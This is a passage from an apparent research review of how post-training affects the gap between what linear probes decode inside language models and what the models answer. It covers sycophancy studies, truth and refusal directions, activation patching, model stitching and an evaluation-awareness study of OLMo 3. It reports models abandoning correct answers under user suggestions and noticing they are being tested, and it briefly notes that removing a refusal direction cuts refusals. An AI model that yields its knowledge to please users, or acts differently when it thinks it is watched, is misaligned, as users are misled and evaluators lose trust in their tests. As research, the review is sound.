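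Naming a wrong answer was even more effective. Post-trained models followed suggestions like "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly when the suggestion came before the question. They changed 61–100% of those answers when it came as a reply to their own answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most certain answers at every stage of post-training. If a model were adjusting to new evidence, its changes should depend on how certain it was, so this looks more like compliance. But the Llama 3.1 base model also changed about half of its answers regardless of certainty, so post-training can't be the only cause.

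Other studies disagree about which training stage leads models to give way when challenged. According to Yao and colleagues, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that this behavior grows mainly during preference training, while Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters already give way about half the time.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that is hard to reconcile with the single-suggestion results. The study used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, wrongly answered examples and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. The table shows how often a cue made a model switch from a correct answer to the wrong answer the cue pointed to.

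| Changed answers | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Yao and colleagues found that base models changed more answers after a single suggestion, but four of these five base models changed far fewer. The studies used different kinds of cue, which may explain part of the disagreement. The table also gives counts rather than rates, so a base model's count could be low because it answered few questions correctly without a cue.

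### Can a probe still find the correct answer?

Neither study trained a probe to find the correct answer after the model gave way. Yao and colleagues measured only output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model will give way, with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.82 on datasets left out of training.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, probed for the correct answer in three models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They gave the models medical questions with hints towards a wrong answer and varied the expertise of the person giving the hint. At a late layer, both linear and more flexible probes became worse at finding the correct answer, and the decline was greater when the hint came from a higher authority. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also reports that a user's wrong opinion suppresses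 learned knowledge in later layers, but that the user's claimed expertise made no consistent difference.

These results suggest that when the model's answer is wrong, a probe at a late layer would often be wrong too. The gap at that layer would be small because both are wrong, while a probe at an earlier layer might still find the correct answer. Comparing the gap before and after preference training could therefore give different results at different layers.

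Joswin and colleagues call the loss erasure, a strong claim because a probe can miss information that is still present. Gupta and colleagues shifted the internal states away from the direction associated with giving way. This recovered 7–20% of the changed answers, while a random shift recovered under 5%. But they shifted the states at every layer, so they may have prevented the loss rather than reversed it.

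Neither the medical study nor *When Truth Is Overridden* reports a comparison of training stages, so it is still an open question whether preference training makes the correct answer harder to decode when a model gives way.

### A reward for working code

In one branch of OLMo 3 7B, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with a reward for code. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested checkpoints from this branch on their recall task, which had no direct connection to the reward.

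They report two analyses, which give different pictures of the probe.

| Accuracy during training on code | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, ten assignments per prompt | 0.590 | 0.510 | −0.080 |
| Probe on held-out trials | — | — | No detected trend |
| Separate analysis: refitted probe | 0.864 | 0.792 | −0.072 |
| Separate analysis: frozen probe | 0.864 | 0.714 | −0.150 |

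Over the 2,400 training steps analyzed in the first two rows, the model's answers got worse, while the probe's accuracy did not clearly change. If it held steady, the gap widened by about 8 percentage points.

In the separate analysis, however, a refitted probe also showed a statistically significant decline (p = 0.012). If this decline applies to the same trials as the answers, the probe and the answers fell by almost the same amount, and the gap barely changed. The reward for code would then have weakened both the answers and the information that a linear probe can find.

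The paper does not reconcile these results. Part of the difference may come from which checkpoints each analysis includes. The first analysis lists five checkpoints from during training, but the p-value for the frozen probe, 0.0004, is what a perfectly steady decline across seven checkpoints would give. Finding no trend across a handful of checkpoints is also weak evidence that nothing changed. Deciding whether the gap widened would require measuring the answers and the refitted probe on the same prompts at every checkpoint.

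Roughly half of the frozen probe's larger loss in accuracy occurred because the probe no longer suited the model, rather than because the information had become harder to find. The frozen probe's accuracy fell further than that of the answers, so a researcher who relied on this probe alone would have concluded that the gap had narrowed.

The evidence that the reward caused the worse answers is also limited. The comparison uses one training run and 300 trials per checkpoint, and a drop of 8 points is about twice its standard error if the trials are independent. Ravulapalli and Chadha recovered part of the lost accuracy by shifting the model's internal states towards the probe's choice, so at least some of the information remained usable. As with the OLMo 2 checkpoints, though, the released files lack the raw measurements.

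### What the model mentions

Post-training can also strengthen an internal signal without making the model's text reflect it more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use and whether they mention being tested, using four checkpoints of OLMo 3 at both 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Their probe is the average difference between the model's internal states on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggests a real user and the other an evaluation, as in "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In the base models, this direction already separated real user requests from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. The separation improved at SFT and changed little afterward. The directions at the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were almost identical, with a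 cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction.

The researchers sampled three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response showed any awareness of being tested.

| Responses with any sign of awareness | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final Think version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

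At SFT, the probe became more accurate and the model mentioned tests more often. But at every checkpoint, the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. Across the six final models, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, about what random directions gave.

This gap is looser than the one on factual questions, because nobody asked the models whether they were being tested, so leaving it unmentioned isn't a wrong answer. All 1,000 prompts also came from an evaluation, so the correlation compares tests only with other tests. A probe could separate tests from ordinary requests perfectly and still predict poorly which test prompts a model will comment on.

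The rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Heidari and colleagues used a looser scoring instruction, 57–67% of the post-trained OLMo 3 responses counted as showing some awareness, compared with 9–15% for the base models. Most of the extra cases they examined were about following instructions or playing a role and didn't mention a test. The stricter judge therefore seems more reliable, but part of the rise from the base model could come from post-trained models writing out more of their reasoning.

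Adding the internal direction to the model's states still made remarks about testing more common. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this effect grew with each stage of post-training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was strongest in the base version, weakened after SFT and partly returned in the final version. Post-training therefore did not consistently strengthen the direction's effect on the text, even within one model family.

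### Separating the reward from everything else

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward. Between two OLMo checkpoints, the training objective, the data and the model's starting point all change, and Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that their results can't show the effect of any one objective. The shopping study comes closer because it compares models before and after RLHF, but it has no comparison model trained on the same scenarios with a reward for accurate claims. DPO had opposite effects on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so a result from one training recipe may not hold for the method in general.

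The case for rewarding correctness is also mostly theoretical so far. None of the studies here fits a probe both before and after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to the same kind of question. The 2024 experiment by Liang, Song and colleagues came close, but it lacks probe results after training.

The design of Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment could also work for preference training and reinforcement learning. Researchers would train three copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts for the same number of steps, rewarding one for correctness, one for approval and one at random. They would then refit the probes and compare their results with the models' answers on the same held-out questions to measure how each reward changed the gap. Repeating the runs from both a base model and an SFT checkpoint would show whether the order of the stages matters.

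## Where in the network does post-training change the answer?

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved two models' answers about negated statements and worsened many answers about authorship, while the probes' scores usually moved much less. This could be because post-training changes what a model represents, so that its internal states for "The city of Bokaro is not in China" contain information they lacked before. Or post-training may leave those states unchanged and change only the readout, the computation that turns them into "True" or "False".

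Researchers can test these accounts by moving internal states between the base and post-trained versions of a model. This usually works because the two versions have the same architecture and post-training starts from the base model's weights. If post-training changes only the readout, the post-trained model should answer as well with the base model's states for a statement as with its own. Giving the base model the post-trained model's states for that statement should not improve its answers.

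### Facts, truth and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: the base model, the developer's finished Instruct model, and a version that other groups had put through SFT only. To find the internal states on which a true-or-false judgment depends, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and store its internal states.
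2. Run it on a false statement that differs only in the subject, "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one state with the stored state from the same layer and position, and let the model compute the rest.

If the replacement pushes the answer towards "TRUE", the judgment depends on information in that state. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which states influence the answer. These were mostly at the city, the country and the last token of the prompt.

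The maps hardly differed between versions. For Llama, the correlation between the base model's map and each post-trained model's map was about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, including one built from facts in the SFT data. For Mistral, it was at least 0.97 except on one set, where the SFT model called most false statements true. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training does not change where a model stores facts. That conclusion is a little strong, because the method finds states that influence a judgment, not the weights that store the fact. They also set the lower half of each map's scale to zero before comparing, which hides small changes.

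They then took the replacement state from a different version of the model. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. When the Llama base model received states from the Instruct model, its map for plain city statements differed from its usual one by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negated city statements, the difference reached 1.0, even at the city and country names. So post-training seems to keep the old representations usable while adding new ones that the base model can't always use. This is evidence against the idea that post-training changes only the readout.

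The direction that separates true from false changed much less. Du and colleagues computed it at the last token of the prompt by subtracting averages:

truth direction = average state for true statements − average state for false statements

A probe can use this direction as its weights. The table shows how well two such probes classified statements using the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each test used a topic left out of the probe's training data.

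| Test topic | Probe from the Instruct model | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe was about as accurate as the Instruct model's own. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the Instruct model's answers about as effectively as using the Instruct model's direction. The base model's direction produced 0.66–0.90 of the largest possible shift, compared with 0.62–0.88 for the Instruct model's.

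For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Du and colleagues found refusal directions in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The instruct model refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its states cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. The base model itself refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it had much less of this behaviour to begin with. Its direction can still affect a post-trained model, though, since adding it made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

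Truth judgments thus seem to rely on a distinction that pretraining already provides, whereas post-training builds much of refusal. But the truth prompts all included four solved examples, which can improve a base model's answers without any training. The examples may therefore hide differences in readout that would appear if the questions were asked without them.

### Moving a probe, a block of layers or a single state

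Laubrock asked the bare question and used three techniques to find out where the change in the answers came from.

**Probe transfer** tests whether two checkpoints represent a distinction in the same direction. A probe trained on one checkpoint classifies, without retraining, the other checkpoint's states for held-out texts. The transfer deficit is how much lower this probe's d' is than that of a probe trained and tested on the same checkpoint, averaged over transfer both ways.

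**Model stitching** tests which layers' weights carry a change:

1. Run the prompt through the lowest layers of one checkpoint, for example the first 8 of 32.
2. Pass the resulting states, at every position, to the next layer of the other checkpoint.
3. Let that checkpoint's remaining layers compute the answer.

**Activation patching** tests at which positions in the prompt the change sits:

1. Run one checkpoint, the donor, on the prompt and store its states after a given layer.
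2. Run the other checkpoint, the recipient, on the same prompt and replace its states after that layer with the donor's, but only at chosen positions, such as the words of the text.
3. Let the recipient's remaining layers compute the answer.

Laubrock expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the difference between the two checkpoints:

share transferred = (d' of the patched recipient − d' of the recipient) / (d' of the donor − d' of the recipient)

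Patching every position at once is the same as stitching at that layer, so the two techniques don't provide independent evidence.

### Authorship: a change in the positions after the text

The authorship prompt has an instruction, then the German text, then the question and the cue "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). The states for the text therefore can't depend on the question, but the states for the question and the cue can depend on the text.

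Probes transferred well at the text's own positions, where the average deficit was at most 0.15 at any depth in the network. Many of these probes were at their ceiling, which makes a deficit hard to detect, but the largest deficit was still only 0.16 on the short chats, where most probes were below their ceiling. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average deficit was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

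This looks like a change of readout, with two reservations. In the Gemma 3 models, even the text states had changed noticeably by a general measure of similarity, so a probe can transfer even when much else about the states is different. A large deficit at the last position is also weak evidence that the answers changed. In the fine-tuning experiment on OLMo 2, training on random labels barely changed the answers, yet it produced a deficit of 0.86 on the newspaper segments, compared with 2.09 for correct labels.

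For the stitching experiments, Laubrock used the base and SFT checkpoints of Apertus and OLMo 2, which both have 32 layers. SFT had worsened both models' answers on the textbook summaries.

| Textbook summaries, d' of the answers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
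| Lower layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |

The lower layers determined how well the stitched models did. Models with base layers at the bottom did at least as well as the base model, while those with SFT layers at the bottom did about as badly as the SFT model or worse. SFT therefore changed more than the last steps before the answer, since otherwise the upper layers would have determined the result.

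The short chats fit this pattern less well. The first 8 base layers removed the effect of SFT in Apertus, and the first 4 removed most of it in OLMo 2. The first 8 SFT layers did not produce the effect in either model, but the first 16 did.

Patching shows where the difference is by the middle of the network. The next table gives the results after layer 16, again for the textbook summaries. For OLMo 2, the two rows on text states give the range over all 12 layers tested.

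| d' of the answers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unpatched | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| with SFT states for the text | 0.43 | −0.17 to −0.05 |
| with SFT states after the text | −0.42 | −0.61 |
| SFT model, unpatched | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| with base states for the text | −0.11 | −0.61 to −0.44 |
| with base states after the text | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Exchanging the text's own states at this layer changed almost nothing. Exchanging the states after the text transferred the whole difference, in both models and in both directions. On the chats, where SFT had improved OLMo 2's answers, exchanging the text's own states again made almost no difference. Exchanging the states after the text transferred most or all of the change, except that putting base states into OLMo 2's SFT model removed only part of the improvement. The location of the change therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the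 answers got better or worse.

The two results are compatible. The early layers process every position, including the question and the cue, so their weights affect what the later positions pick up from the text. By layer 16, the later positions already contain most of the information they need. Replacing the text states at layer 16 can't undo what the later positions have already taken from them, so the lack of an effect there doesn't prove that the text states are irrelevant.

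To check this, Laubrock repeated the patching at layers from 2 to 32. Patching the text states never transferred the difference in OLMo 2, but it partly did in the lower half of Apertus. Patching the SFT model's text states into the base model lowered the base model's d' from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33 at layers 2 to 12. Patching the base model's text states into the SFT model raised the SFT model's d' from −0.04 to between 0.10 and 0.26 at layers 4 to 12. From layer 14 on, the text states had no effect in either model.

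The instruction before the text also contributed in the lower layers. At layers 6 to 10 of OLMo 2, it transferred 34–48% of the difference into the base model, about as much as the positions after the text. The instruction already names the two options, human and AI, so it can influence how the model processes the text even before it reaches the question.

### Negated statements: a repair in the middle layers

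For the negated statements, the default prompt contains the question, the statement, an instruction to answer in one word, and the cue "Answer:", in that order. Laubrock stitched the same two pairs of checkpoints and scored them on 300 pairs of statements, for which the maximum d' is 4.15.

| Negated statements, d' of the answers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| SFT model | 3.20 | 4.15 |
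| First 8 layers from base, the rest from SFT | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| First 16 layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.38 | −0.94 |

The SFT model's answers were still repaired when the first 8 of its 32 layers were replaced with the base model's, but not when the first 16 were. The repair therefore depends mainly on the weights in layers 9 to 16, which are later than the layers that mattered for authorship.

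The two models differ in where the repair first appears in the prompt. Laubrock patched across layers using 100 pairs of statements. Patching the SFT model's states for the statement alone into the OLMo 2 base model after layer 12 raised the base model's d' from 0.34 to 2.59, which closed 82% of the gap to the SFT model's d' of 3.09.

| Share of the repair transferred to the OLMo 2 base model | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
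|---|---|---|---|---|
| States for the statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| States after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

Each figure comes from a separate patch, so the two rows don't have to add up to 100%. Between layers 12 and 16, most of the repair shifts from the statement's words to the positions after them. From layer 20 on, the statement's states no longer matter, and patching the last position alone produces most of the repair.

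In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, while the states after the statement already transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. The repair therefore arises mainly after the statement, in the positions where the model prepares its answer.

The OLMo 2 result favours the idea that SFT taught the model a missing step, combining the fact with the word "not", over the idea that the model had already worked out the answer and only failed to express it. When the base model's upper layers received the SFT model's states for the statement, they gave mostly correct answers. This suggests that those layers could use a properly processed negation, but that the base model's own states for the statement had not supplied one.

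Because the question comes first in this prompt, it may affect how the SFT model processes the statement. Laubrock therefore also put the statement first. The SFT model's states for the statement still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12, so SFT must have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence before the question appears. With the statement first, the same patch didn't repair Apertus at any layer, and at some layers it made the base model's reversed answers worse.

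Two other models fall between these cases. In Gemma 3 4B, putting the post-trained model's states for the statement into the base model repaired at most 19% of the base model's deficit. But putting the base model's states for the statement into the post-trained model at layer 11 cut its d' from 3.42 to 0.09. The post-trained states for the statement are apparently necessary for the repair in this model, but far from sufficient. In Gemma 3 12B, the states for the statement repaired up to 45% of the deficit, while those for the instruction and question before it repaired 90% a third of the way up the network. Both Gemma base models rarely used the words "True" and "False", so these numbers are less reliable.

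### Why "only the readout changes" is too simple

The evidence that post-training changed only the readout is strongest for authorship in OLMo 2, where the text's states never transferred the difference, and weakest for negation in the same model, where they transferred most of it. The other cases are mixed. One round of SFT can therefore change the readout for one judgment and the representation for another, so a claim about what post-training does to the model as a whole is probably too broad.

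The contrast between the accounts also depends on which internal states count as representation. Laubrock treats the states for the text as the representation and most of what happens afterwards as readout. But the states for the question and the cue are also internal, and a probe can be right or wrong on them. At the last position, some probes got worse after post-training. If everything before the final layer counts as representation, post-training changed the representation in all of these cases.

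In the stitching results, the weights that mattered were in the lower half of the network. This doesn't support another implication of the word "readout", that developers could adjust a thin final layer of processing without touching the rest. It also qualifies the superficial alignment hypothesis. Much of what the model represents about a text survives post-training, but the change that produces different answers isn't confined to format or to the last few layers.

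### Hybrids that fall outside the range of both parents

A stitched or patched model is a hybrid that nobody trained. If a swap only moved a change from one checkpoint to another, the hybrid's score should lie between the scores of the two original models. Several hybrids scored outside that range. When Laubrock replaced the first layer of the Apertus base model with the SFT model's first layer, d' on the textbook summaries rose to 0.73, well above both the base model (0.43) and the SFT model (−0.04). With the first 8 layers replaced, it fell to −0.50, well below both. That second hybrid also gave only 39% of its probability to the two answer words, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the SFT model.

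Laubrock scored 18 hybrids of each model on the summaries, and 6 from Apertus and 4 from OLMo 2 did reliably better or worse than both parent checkpoints. The upper layers of a hybrid receive states unlike those they were trained on, and this mismatch may have effects that neither checkpoint shows. A large effect from the first 8 layers therefore shows that their weights are enough to change the hybrid's answers, but not that the original SFT model computes the difference there.

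Laubrock ran a control with statements about diverse facts, where SFT had hardly changed the models' judgments. Only one of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range, so stitching doesn't disrupt judgments in general. But the models judged those statements far better than chance, and a small disturbance rarely reorders well-separated scores. Their answers on the textbook summaries were close to chance, so the same disturbance could reorder many texts. Laubrock didn't run a control on a judgment that was near chance and that SFT left unchanged.

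This concern is greatest for the authorship results, where checkpoints differ by only 0.4 to 0.5. The repair of negation is much larger than any of these stray effects, at about 2.6 in OLMo 2 and 5.0 in Apertus.

### Chat-template tokens

Some chat-template tokens, which mark the user's and the assistant's turns, come between the user's text and the answer, much as the question and the cue do in Laubrock's prompts. They are therefore a natural place to look for the effects of post-training.

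Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B without choosing a judgment in advance. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models from their internal states. Each feature has a strength f, which both models share, and a separate vector d for each model:

reconstructed state of a model = sum over features of (f × that model's d) + a constant

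If a feature's vector is long in the chat model and close to zero in the base model, chat training seems to have added the feature. Counting these features gives an estimate of how many were added, but Minder and colleagues found that the usual method of learning features makes the estimate too high. The method penalises long vectors, which can shrink a base-model vector to zero even when the base model has a weaker form of the feature. It can also split one shared concept into separate features for the two models. Many of the 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model had one of these problems.

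A different training method, which keeps only the strongest features instead of penalising long vectors, largely avoided them. The features it found to be specific to the chat model concerned the role of chat-template tokens, false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. The false-information feature suggests that chat training added something related to truth, even though Du and colleagues found that the general truth direction stayed much the same. The comparison covers one small model at one middle layer.

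Laubrock cites this study and two others as evidence that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the template tokens. Leong and colleagues (2025) argue that the safety mechanisms of aligned models tend to rely on these tokens. Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the stored states of earlier positions between fine-tuned and base models, and found that fine-tuned behaviours transferred mainly through the template and the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation).

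Laubrock's main prompts had no template, but the change was still largely in the positions after the text. The special tokens may therefore matter mainly because they are in the positions where the model identifies what it has to do with the text.

### Information that stays but stops mattering

All these experiments concern information that would help the model answer. Post-training may treat information differently if nothing in the new training rewards using it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, distinguish three things that can happen to it:

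- It is erased if a probe can no longer recover it.
- It is rerouted if a probe can still recover it but the model's decisions no longer depend on it.
- It is rescaled if the decisions still depend on it but it accounts for less of the variation in the internal states.

Of the three possibilities, only rerouting would widen the gap between what probes find and what the model answers. To tell them apart, the researchers needed to know exactly what a model should represent, so they trained small transformers on artificial sequences. A hidden process generated each sequence, and its current state determined which symbols were likely to come next. The best possible predictor keeps a list of probabilities, called the belief state, for how likely each hidden state is given the symbols so far.

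The researchers then post-trained the models with a reward that depended on only part of the hidden state. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a probe recovered the part of the information ignored by the reward that affects the next symbol almost as well as before (98% of the base model's value). But the effect of the ignored information on the model's decisions fell to 15% of its original size, so SFT had changed how the model used this information.

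Reinforcement learning did not do this when it included a penalty for moving away from the base model. At almost the same average reward as SFT, the decisions depended on the ignored information as much as before. The reason lies in the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ base model's probability × exp(expected reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward depends only on whether an answer names the right country, "India" and "Republic of India" get the same reward, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Whatever led the base model to prefer one wording in a given context still has that effect after training. SFT replaces the base model's preferences with those of whoever wrote the examples. Without the penalty, the reinforcement learning objective doesn't favor keeping the base model's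 preferences either, and Li, Zheng and colleagues note that most current recipes omit the penalty.

Post-training rarely erased information. It did so only in runs that were ten times as long as usual and used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and only when neither the reward nor the next symbol depended on that information.

In the small models, training rotated the directions that represented the ignored information by 20 to 77 degrees, even with the penalty. A frozen probe trained on the base model then failed, but a refitted probe showed that the information was intact. A similar rotation could partly explain the deficits that Laubrock found at the last position.

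Information that a probe can recover may still be hard to use. The researchers froze each network and trained a new linear output on a task that required the ignored information. The output learned the task in 154 to 244 steps on the base models, but had not learned it after 2,000 steps on the SFT models, where the information accounted for much less of the variation. A high probe score after post-training therefore doesn't guarantee that a little more fine-tuning would make the model use the information in its answers.

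Li, Zheng and colleagues tested whether real language models behave similarly by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3.5 4B. Each model read 20,000 tokens from an artificial process it had never seen, and linear probes estimated the belief state from its internal states. R² measures the probes' accuracy and is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. The best R² over all layers was between 0.85 and 0.99, and post-training changed it by at most 0.05.

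Over the same checkpoints, the variation in the internal states became concentrated in fewer directions, and the effective number of directions fell by 12 to 19% in the upper half of the network. Probes still found the belief state, so this drop does not mean that post-training discarded it.

The result agrees with the other evidence that much of what a model represents survives post-training. But it covers only small models from one family. A model must also work out the belief state from the prompt instead of recalling it, so the result doesn't show that facts stored during pretraining survive equally well.

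## What gap remains in aligned models, and does reasoning reduce it?

Much of what a base model represents survives post-training, so an assistant may still give worse answers than its internal states would allow. On factual questions, the gap in three post-trained models averaged 40%. Studies of other tasks also report large gaps. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested grammar, and *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) had models look for parallel phrases in Latin sermons. In *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), models had to identify what kind of help a user's request calls for, such as looking something up or changing a booking.

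| Task | Post-trained models | Probe | Model's answers | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, worst question type | Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 25.0% | On verbs missing from its training data, the probe scores 47.2% |
| Parallel phrases | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.18 | Distance between the phrases alone scores 0.98 |
| Kind of help needed | Four models, 7–9 billion parameters | 92.5–94.8% | 54–69% | Classifiers that see only the text score 83–86% |

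The controls explain a good part of the probes' lead, and they leave the first two gaps looking much less impressive.

### Three levels in one grammar test

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that always picks the name nearest to "leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. Lu and colleagues wrote 24 sentences of each kind, in English, Chinese and German, and checked for the right name at three levels:

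- The name is decodable if a linear probe can recover it from the internal states at some layer.
- The output layer ranks it correctly if the right name scores higher when the researchers multiply an intermediate state by the matrix that normally turns the final state into token scores.
- The model says it if the right name gets the higher probability after a question such as "Who is understood to leave early?"

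The middle level needs no trained classifier, so it can't succeed just because a probe learned the task from its labels.

| Qwen3 0.6B Instruct | Decodable | Ranked by the output layer | Said |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Promised" sentences, direct question | 90.3% | — | 25.0% |
| All 48 sentences, average of two question formats | 83.3% | 66.7% | 51.0% |

Lu and colleagues also show the 66.7% next to the 25.0% and 90.3%, but the 66.7% covers all 48 sentences. It is also weak evidence, because guessing on 48 two-way choices has a standard error of about 7 points and the paper reports the best of many layers. Luck alone could plausibly produce a score above 60%.

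The results for both kinds of sentence suggest that the instruct model scored 25.0% on "promised" sentences, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it favored the name nearest to the verb. On the direct question, it picked that name in 32 of the 48 sentences, while the base model did so in only 16. Neither version clearly distinguished "told" sentences from "promised" ones. The base model therefore did worst on the "told" sentences, with 37.5% against 91.7% for the probe. Instruction tuning mainly reversed the base model's bias, which moved the largest gap to the "promised" sentences.

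The probe could have reached 90.3% by memorising which verbs go with which answer, because all eight German "promised" sentences used the same verb. When Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs left out of its training data, its accuracy on "promised" sentences fell to 47.2% for the instruct model and 50.0% for the base model. In Qwen3 14B Instruct, it fell only from 98.6% to 97.2%, so the larger model's states do seem to represent who leaves.

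The 14-billion-parameter model is therefore the better test of a gap, and its answers depended on the question format. It answered 79.2% of the "promised" sentences correctly when asked directly, and 58.3% when it had to choose between two descriptions. But the order of the options affected its choice. Averaging over both orders gave 93.8% and 95.8% on two versions of the choice, close to the probe's accuracy. Another scoring method, without this averaging, gave 50%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the gap persists at 14 billion parameters, but much of it seems to come from how they asked the questions.

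### Grammar before and after instruction tuning

Lu and colleagues tested five pairs of base and instruct models on the same 48 sentences.

| Base → instruct, % correct | Answers | Probe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.4 → 51.0 | 93.8 → 83.3 | 34.4 → 32.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.8 → 77.1 | 98.6 → 95.8 | 27.8 → 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3 → 51.0 | 81.2 → 62.5 | 24.0 → 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.8 → 70.8 | 95.8 → 75.0 | 25.0 → 4.2 |
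| Gemma 4 E4B | 56.2 → 46.9 | 60.4 → 66.7 | 4.2 → 19.8 |

The gap narrowed in four of the five pairs, but the answers improved only in Qwen3 1.7B. In the other three, the gap narrowed because the probe got worse. Lu and colleagues argue that instruction tuning harms a model's use of information more than the information itself. Their evidence is the smallest Qwen3 pair, where the answers lost 14% of their accuracy and the probe lost 11%, although the probe lost more in percentage points. The 95% intervals for these scores are at least 23 points wide, so most of the changes could be due to chance.

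Instruction tuning may also delay the point at which the information a probe finds can affect the model's answers. In patching experiments, the researchers copied internal states from one sentence into another of the same kind and looked for the layer where this most improved the answers. In two base models, that layer was at or close to the one where the probe worked best, while in two instruct models it was ten layers later. However, only Qwen3 0.6B allows a direct comparison before and after tuning.

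### Parallel phrases: scale, training or both?

The Latin task uses 80 sermons by Augustine, who liked to build phrases on the same pattern, such as "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened". Given one phrase, the model has to rank others by how parallel they are to it. McGovern and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision. For each true parallel in a ranking, they calculated the share of true parallels among the phrases up to and including it, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1.

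The prompted models ranked 20 candidates. If only one is a true parallel, a random order scores on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) / 20 ≈ 0.18

Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored 0.178 when prompted and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.171, so both were more or less guessing.

The probe's inputs came from running the model on the whole sermon, so they could reflect where each phrase stood, whereas the prompts listed the candidates in random order to hide this. Position is informative because parallel phrases usually stand close together. Ranking candidates by distance alone scored 0.98, better than the probe's 0.93. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore be weak evidence of whether the small model recognised the rhetoric.

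GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could still do the shuffled task from prompts alone, scoring 0.90 and 0.91. The study can't show whether their success came from scale, training or both. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters didn't help Llama, which is some evidence against size alone, at least in that range. Instruction tuning hardly changed the probe's score, which was 0.928 on the base model and 0.926 on the instruct model. But the published comparison has no prompted base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning improved the answers. The closed models also differ from Llama in their pretraining data and every later stage of training.

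A second task suggests that better expression isn't the whole explanation. The models had to match short stories that illustrate the same proverb. The probe and the prompted Llama models all scored about 0.35, while the closed models reached 0.82. Expressing everything the probe found in Llama 1B would not have closed that gap, so the closed models must have extracted information from the stories that the probe could not find in Llama 1B.

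### Recognising what a request needs

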